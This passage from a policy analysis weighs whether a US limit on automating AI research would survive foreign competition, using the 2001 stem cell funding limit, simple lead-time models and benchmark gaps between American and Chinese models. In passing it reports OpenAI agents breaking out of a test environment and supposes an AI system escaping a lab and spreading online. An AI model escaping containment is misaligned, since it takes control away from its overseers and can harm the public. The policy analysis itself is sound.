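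A limit on research would give foreign firms little reason to design out American products. European manufacturers removed American parts from their satellites because US export controls applied to any satellite that contained them. Under a research limit, a German software firm that built on an American model would take on no duty to the US government, so it would gain no legal advantage by switching. If the law also restricted use, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, customers might avoid a supplier whose product could become illegal.

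A European firm that won a satellite order over an American competitor got money and practice. An American research limit would give a Chinese AI company time to catch up, but it would bring the company neither money nor practice until the American product fell behind. Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) reports that the Speaker voiced this fear in September.

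Studies of chip firms found little sign that lost sales had cut their research budgets. That finding is not reassuring about a research limit, which reduces what a company gets for its research budget even if the budget stays the same. In the short run, the company might earn more if it moved computing power from research to serving customers, as IFP proposes. A company short of chips could sell that capacity immediately.

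Firms and staff moving abroad would be a bigger danger for a research limit than it was for the satellite rules. Moving a factory to France would not have freed American parts or technical data from the State Department's control. But if a research limit covered only laboratories in the United States, a company could rent a data centre abroad and have its AI do the research there. Congress could apply the limit to American companies wherever they work, as it already does for Americans who help with certain foreign weapons programs. It could also require a licence to send the most advanced model weights to a foreign data centre. A research limit might therefore need an export control to work.

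Researchers could also leave for foreign employers. Many technical staff at the leading AI companies were born abroad, and people who have moved countries once may find it easier to do so again.

The companies' leaders are less hostile to limits than the satellite makers were, though they want any slowdown to be coordinated. Amodei said in December that the United States should pause only if China does too. He called the chances of that "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). We can infer little from this about whether the companies would stay if a limit applied to them alone.

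### The 2001 limit on stem cell research

The United States has restricted its own researchers before. In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. Private, state and local money remained unrestricted. A scientist who used both federal and other money had to keep two separate laboratories.

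*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found that after 2002, foreign teams published significantly more original research using or creating human embryonic stem cells than American teams did. A database search for November 1998 to the end of 2004 returned 1,392 articles on these cells, of which 132 reported such research. Of the 108 papers from 2002 to 2004 whose journals were ranked, 53 came from foreign teams, 32 from American teams and 23 from international collaborations.

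American institutions were still entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. In 2004, 50 institutions published their first paper using the cells, and 21 of them were American. American papers also tended to appear in more influential journals.

This study had no comparison field, so it could not show how much of the gap came from the policy. Other countries were expanding their research in many fields at the time. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines that federal money could not support, so American scientists could in principle have done most of the foreign work with federal grants. If the policy caused the gap, it probably did so partly by making the field look risky.

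Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, added a comparison with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both fields began with American breakthroughs in 1998, few laboratories could switch between them, and the Bush policy affected only one. The economists took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report and 51 on RNA interference from a company's list. They then counted the later papers that cited each one, up to 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Their estimate amounts to a ratio of two changes:

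Effect = (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for stem cells) / (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for RNA interference)

A result of 1 would mean that American stem cell research had kept up as well as American research on RNA interference. The result for 2002–03 was about 0.41, so American stem cell output was 59% below the expected level. Output was 29% below that level in 2004–07, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

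The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. Foreign collaboration also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell more.

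The study also found a shortfall of 51% in 2001, which seems too early to be an effect of the policy. Bush announced it that August, and the economists assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but the outcome was not clear until December 2000, so that uncertainty could have affected only papers published later in 2001. Something else may therefore account for part of the measured loss.

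The result also depends on the comparison field. When the comparison is with other kinds of stem cell research, only the drop in 2002–03 was significant. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could switch from embryonic cells to other stem cells, but switching would have made the gap look larger.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) covers a longer period and finds no significant overall loss. It compares countries' shares of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with their shares of papers in the two comparison fields.

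| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules or norms | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies can both be right. By this count, only 42 papers on the cells appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a large early shortfall barely affects the total for the whole period. Together, the studies suggest that the United States lost several years of progress relative to other countries and then caught up.

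State governments contributed $250 million to this research in 2007 alone. But little state money had arrived when the recovery began in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners probably mattered more at first.

The recovery may not have lasted. *The race is on* found that American publication slowed relative to publication abroad between 2008 and 2010, and fell in 2010. By then scientists could reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones, which may have drawn some Americans to other work.

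### Relocation of scientists and research

Many people expected American stem cell scientists to emigrate. In a survey of 378 such scientists and 1,029 other medical researchers, the stem cell scientists were 5.3 times as likely to have received a job offer from abroad, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*. But the survey found too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions, as BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* points out, and not everyone who receives an offer accepts it.

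The addresses on scientists' later papers show that moves abroad rose briefly in 2003 and then fell back. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and for a while more of the scientists who changed cities went there.

Research crossed borders more through collaboration than through scientists moving abroad. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of American papers on the cells had foreign co-authors. American scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. The policy also encouraged other countries to enter the field. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries.

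Companies may also have been affected, although the policy did not restrict what they did with their own money. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted new cell therapy projects entering development. American companies went from 26 in 2002 to 10 in 2005, while foreign companies went from 5 to 24. American companies led again in 2006. The funding limit can hardly explain the whole swing, since more than 40% of the projects they analyzed used patients' own cells, which do not come from embryos. The yearly counts are also small, so a few projects could noticeably change the comparison.

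### A funding limit compared with a binding one

American stem cell scientists could avoid the limit on federal grants by finding other funding. AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar limit would barely affect them. A binding limit would forbid certain research no matter who paid for it, so private donors and state governments could not keep it going. Doing the work in foreign laboratories would then be the main way around the law.

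The restrictive countries in Vakili and colleagues' study are therefore a better guide than the United States. Most of them made at least some research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Their share of that field was 56 to 61% lower than their share of the comparison fields. Japan had 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers but 9 to 10% of the papers in the comparison fields, and Germany had 4% against 7 to 8%.

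Even this comparison may overstate the effect of the law. The researchers had to use judgment in classifying countries, and counted cultural norms as well as legislation. Countries that restricted the research probably also had fewer scientists who wanted to do it. On the other hand, some restrictions were partial. Germany, for example, let scientists study existing lines.

Falling behind would also do more harm in AI than it did in stem cell research. University scientists publish their results, so an American doctor could learn from a discovery made in Singapore, but AI companies often keep their methods secret. American stem cell scientists took about six years to recover. A similar setback in AI, where the American lead is estimated at eight months, would give a rival enough time to take the lead and keep it for years.

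### Three purposes of a research limit

The Bush policy responded to ethical objections to creating and destroying embryos for research. It could keep federal money out of such work even if laboratories in Singapore continued it. Similarly, whether foreign competition defeats a limit on automating AI research depends on the limit's purpose, which could be to deny a capability to others, prevent accidents in American laboratories, or slow the world's most advanced work.

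A limit meant to keep people from having a capability fails once they can get it from abroad. Suppose Congress bars American companies from automating the research that would lead to a model able to design dangerous viruses. If a foreign company builds such a model and publishes the weights, the American limit will have delayed the capability only until that release.

A foreign manufacturer can replace a blocked American sale, but precautions at an American laboratory can prevent accidents there regardless of what foreign laboratories do. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, for example. The causes were internal, and better precautions at OpenAI could have prevented the breakout whatever Chinese companies were doing.

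The obvious objection is that a serious enough accident abroad would harm Americans too. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and spread across the internet, it would not matter to its victims that American laboratories had been careful. This is a good reason to want other countries to adopt the same limit, but it does not make a limit at home useless. Let a be the yearly chance that an American laboratory causes a worldwide disaster, and b the chance that a foreign one does. If the two are independent, the total risk is:

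1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the American risk, a, is 4% and the foreign risk, b, is 2%. The total risk is then about 5.9%. If a limit cuts a to 1% and b stays the same, the total falls to about 3%. Americans are still exposed to the foreign risk, but their total risk is about half what it was.

The limit has no benefit if it raises the foreign risk by as much as it lowers the American one, which in this example means b rising to 5%. That could happen if American companies moved their riskiest research to countries with weaker rules, or if foreign companies saw a chance to take the lead and became more reckless. The foreign collaboration that helped stem cell scientists would be a serious problem here, because it would move the danger abroad without reducing it.

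The foreign risk could also fall. Abiri argues that countries abandon safeguards because they fear one another's progress. If so, a slower American program might make rivals feel less need to rush. The evidence on stem cells doesn't show which effect would be stronger, since nobody was worried about a worldwide accident with embryonic cells. But the protection from a limit on American companies would probably weaken as foreign companies caught up, because it depends on American companies being ahead and therefore likely to reach the most dangerous capabilities first.

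Whether an American limit would slow the world's most advanced work depends on how much rivals learn from American companies. Suppose a rival that automates would move twice as fast as the limited American companies if it worked independently. If a share d of its progress depends on American work, its pace relative to theirs becomes:

2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d

The rival therefore closes the gap by 1 − d months every month. If it starts eight months behind, it catches up after 8 / (1 − d) months.

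| Share of the rival's progress that depends on American work | Rival's pace after the limit | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 25% | 1.75 | about 11 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 16 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | never |

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. An American limit on research would soon leave Chinese companies in front if they closed the gap mainly through their own research, but it would slow them too if they did so mainly by copying American models.

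In practice the share would not stay constant. A rival has less to copy as it gets closer, so it would either slow down or have to rely more on its own research. Once it was in front, its own ability to automate would determine how fast the frontier advanced.

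## Whether foreign developers could automate AI research too

How soon a rival catches up depends partly on whether it can automate research itself. US law does not require officials to check this before Congress limits automation at home, because the foreign availability test covers only exports. But the test's four criteria (a non-US source, availability in fact, sufficient quantity and comparable quality) are still useful for assessing whether foreign developers could automate AI research.

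An export claim concerns something a buyer can order from a foreign seller, such as a plasma etcher. The exercise has to change for automated AI research, because a Chinese AI company would not need a seller if it could automate research itself. To do that, it would need a capable model, software that lets the model write code and run experiments, and enough chips.

### Chinese developers and their American inputs

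The most likely non-US sources are Chinese companies. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it outscored models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a widely used index of AI ability. Z.ai and Alibaba also make strong models. All five Chinese companies seem to meet this criterion easily because they are foreign.

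Foreign developers' reliance on American inputs complicates the question. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes Epoch AI research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. Trade data also suggested that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. China's dependence on American inputs gives the US government some power over how fast Chinese companies can expand, but the chips already in China will keep working. A model also does not contain the chips that trained it, so it is only loosely comparable to a foreign machine full of American parts.

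Copying the outputs of American models is a closer parallel. Outsiders do not know how much Chinese developers' progress depends on it. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that copying might explain why Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, did poorly on a July test of writing software exploits. A model trained on another model's answers will learn little about hacking if that other model refuses to discuss it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

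This is only a guess, and the weakness did not last. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that the US government had briefly controlled in June. Few people outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5, so Moonshot probably did not copy much from it directly, though it may have learned from other American models.

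Some Chinese developers also use American software. In *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a Conffab talk about Z.ai's models, the speaker recommended Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the models' harness and said almost all Chinese labs or models used it. A harness is the software that lets a model open files, run programs and receive the results. The speaker's reason was that developers should concentrate on the model itself. Anthropic could try to block this use, but a harness is ordinary software and much easier to replace than a chip.

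### Published weights and private tools

Kimi K3.1 Pro is available in fact, since anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Any company with enough hardware can run it, in any country.

The rest of what an AI company uses to automate research is private. It includes agents adapted to the company's own code, records of past experiments, and systems for dividing chips among projects. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which AI models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. A foreign company could not get that system by downloading a model.

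But it could probably build a basic version. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built one in *TasteVal* to test how well models choose experiments. One model, the Researcher, reads a problem in AI research and describes an experiment. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then chooses what to try next, and the process repeats until the models have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

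Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the Researcher's job on eight tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. A large company like Alibaba could surely build a similar system.

Three Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, also served as the Researcher. But the Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so the experiment did not test a system made up only of Chinese models.

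Little is publicly known about how far Chinese companies have automated their own research. There appears to be no equivalent of METR's assessment of Anthropic for any Chinese company. The remark about Claude Code suggests that Chinese developers design their models to work with coding agents, but it doesn't show how much of the research those agents do. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to collect and analyze more information on foreign AI development.

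The weights may not stay public either. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported that some Chinese developers had begun keeping their models closed to make money. It also cited a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits would make the models harder for a company in Brazil to get, but the Chinese companies that built them could still use them.

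### Computing power as quantity

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one published model can supply the whole world. But each experiment takes chip time, and a company that wants to try twice as many ideas at once needs about twice as many chips. Computing power is therefore the closest equivalent of "sufficient quantity".

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Other countries therefore probably can't automate AI research on a large scale for now. How the 90% divides between the two is much less certain. According to ChinaTalk, nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's AI computing power, because satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

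Spending is a rough measure of a country's ability to automate AI research. The Next Web (2026) reports that the United States spends 23 times as much on AI as China, but adds that the gap may be smaller than it appears. The same amount of money also buys different amounts of research in the two countries because wages and chip prices differ.

A company following close behind the leaders may need much less computing power than they do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. These estimates also leave out the failed experiments that came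 before each model, some of which a follower can avoid by watching what worked for others.

Better research judgment can also make up for a shortage of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn treat judgment as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher with twice the judgment gets the same result in half the chip time. They found that this multiplier had doubled about every three months among the best models since December 2025. A Chinese company with a third as many chips as an American one and a model three months behind in research judgment would therefore get about a sixth as much out of its experiments. This estimate is crude because the multiplier measures how quickly one chip reaches a result, and running many experiments side by side is not the same as running them faster.

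Chinese companies would struggle to meet the quantity criterion if it meant matching American research in full. The cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of two to 3.5 a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so a rival with a fixed budget would soon fall behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. But an American limit would make the criterion easier to meet, because if the leaders slowed down, the computing power needed to match them would grow more slowly.

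### How far behind the models are

Most estimates of the gap in model quality are given in months, which sounds more exact than it is. Companies release models in jumps, so there is rarely an American model with the same score as a new Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that one can count from the American model just above, count from the one just below, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them. These methods can give answers that differ by months.

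Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model trailed the first public closed model that had matched or beaten it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

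Epoch AI's index gives a somewhat larger gap. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points. But the index's top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the same rate. Since 2023, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

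Chinese models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields and judged it to be about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. DeepSeek scored 90% on a public science test, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

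*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or some of the questions may have been in the training data. Raschka's three months could be too short for the same reason.

Hacking tests differ on how far open models trail the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in July, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put GLM-5.3 at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber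 Capabilities* (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already break into a small, poorly defended network on its own.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later. If the June export control had still been in force in November, an exporter could have pointed to a downloadable Chinese model with similar results on the three test networks.

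| Source | What the test covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| UK AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | about 5 |

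These figures are all proxies, because none of the tests measures the ability to do AI research. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring whether a model could automate AI research, because some of METR's tasks come from machine learning research. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's mid-year models could work on their own about as well as the best models of late 2024. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's more recent data and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. METR's coverage is patchy, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may skip some releases entirely.

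TasteVal is the most direct test. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their trend only to models at the frontier when they came out, which excluded all three Chinese models. This suggests that the Chinese models trailed in research judgment too, but does not show by how many months.

How much a short lag matters also depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency with chip time doubled every three months, so a model three months behind would need twice as much chip time to get the same result. But their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, so a model three months behind would still reach about 87% of the leader's score.

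The export rule measures quality against the level at which a control begins, so the answer depends on where Congress sets the limit. Fable 5.1 was roughly as good as the best human experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 1.68 and a wide margin of error. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as close to Fable 5.1 in research as it is on general tests, a comparable Chinese product would already exist for a limit set at expert level. If the limit were set at full recursive self-improvement, there would be no comparable product, because no company is known to have achieved it, and the practical question would be who gets there first.

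### How long the lead would last

Suppose the American leader is L months ahead, measured at its present pace. Call that pace 1. If the rival advances at rate r and a limit holds the leader to rate s, the rival gains r − s months of progress every month, and the lead lasts:

L / (r − s) months

If American companies have a six-month lead and their rival keeps up its present pace (r = 1), a complete American halt (s = 0) would use up the lead in six months. If American companies continued at half speed (s = 0.5), the lead would last 12 months.

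Half speed is a reasonable guess for the pace of research under a ban on automating it, since the ban would undo the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. If the ban did not remove the fifth of the speed-up that METR did not attribute to AI, s would be 0.6 and a six-month lead would last 15 months.

Starting with r = 1 is also reasonable, because the gap in months has not changed much. By Raschka's count, open models were 71 days behind when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days behind with DeepSeek-R1, and 64 days behind with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rival that stays the same number of months behind must be progressing as fast as the leader. So if American companies have sped up, their Chinese rivals have too, either by automating their own research or by copying the results of American automation.

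Which of these it is makes a large difference. As before, let d be the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's work. If the leader slows to s, the rival's pace falls to:

r = (1 − d) + ds

If d is one half and the leader slows to half speed, the rival slows to three-quarters speed. The rival then gains only a quarter of a month on the leader each month, so a six-month lead lasts two years.

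| Lead in months | Leader halts, rival independent | Leader at half speed, rival independent | Leader at half speed, half of rival's progress depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Raschka) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 (Epoch AI, early 2026) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 (example) | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 (CAISI) | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The results range from three months to more than two and a half years. Uncertainty about copying matters about as much as uncertainty about the lead.

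The last column is probably too optimistic for the early months of a limit. A rival that is behind can keep copying models the leader has already released, so it would not slow down until it had nearly caught up.

The middle columns could be too optimistic as well. Mozilla found that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, r would be about 1.4. Open models would make up their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months with no American limit, and in about five months if American companies went at half speed. Short trends like this often don't last, though, and UK AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July.

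Nearly all estimates of L also compare public models. American companies may have had private models at the same level months earlier, as Raschka points out, and Chinese companies may have private models too. A research limit would affect private models first, and outsiders cannot measure the gap between the American and Chinese ones.

### China's own rules and pace

The Chinese government also affects r. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021, synthetic media since 2022 and generative AI since 2023, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It requires a security assessment before a public release, which can cause delays, but a company that used an unreleased model only for its own research would apparently not need one.

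The checks also do not seem to focus on dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk wrote in July that the government did not appear to monitor new models for hacking or biology capabilities, and that Kimi K3 had come out apparently without close scrutiny. Its contributors disagreed about what Beijing would do once a Chinese model matched Mythos. One gave a 65% chance that ministries and trusted companies would get it first, while another thought the government would most likely keep it secret. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

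Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called for risk warnings and emergency response systems, and said AI must always remain under human control. Graylin and Rosenwasser see a stronger sign of restraint in Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200. They argue that a country in an all-out race would not turn down the better chip. The decision probably slowed Chinese AI companies in the short run, but if it strengthens China's chip industry, it could make them faster later and less vulnerable to American controls.

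If Beijing restricted the publication of China's best models, as regulators were considering, Chinese research could continue at the same pace while the visible gap grew. The US government might then think it had more time than it did. By contrast, if a Chinese limit on research automation held Chinese companies to the same pace as the limited American ones, r − s would be zero and the American lead would not shrink.
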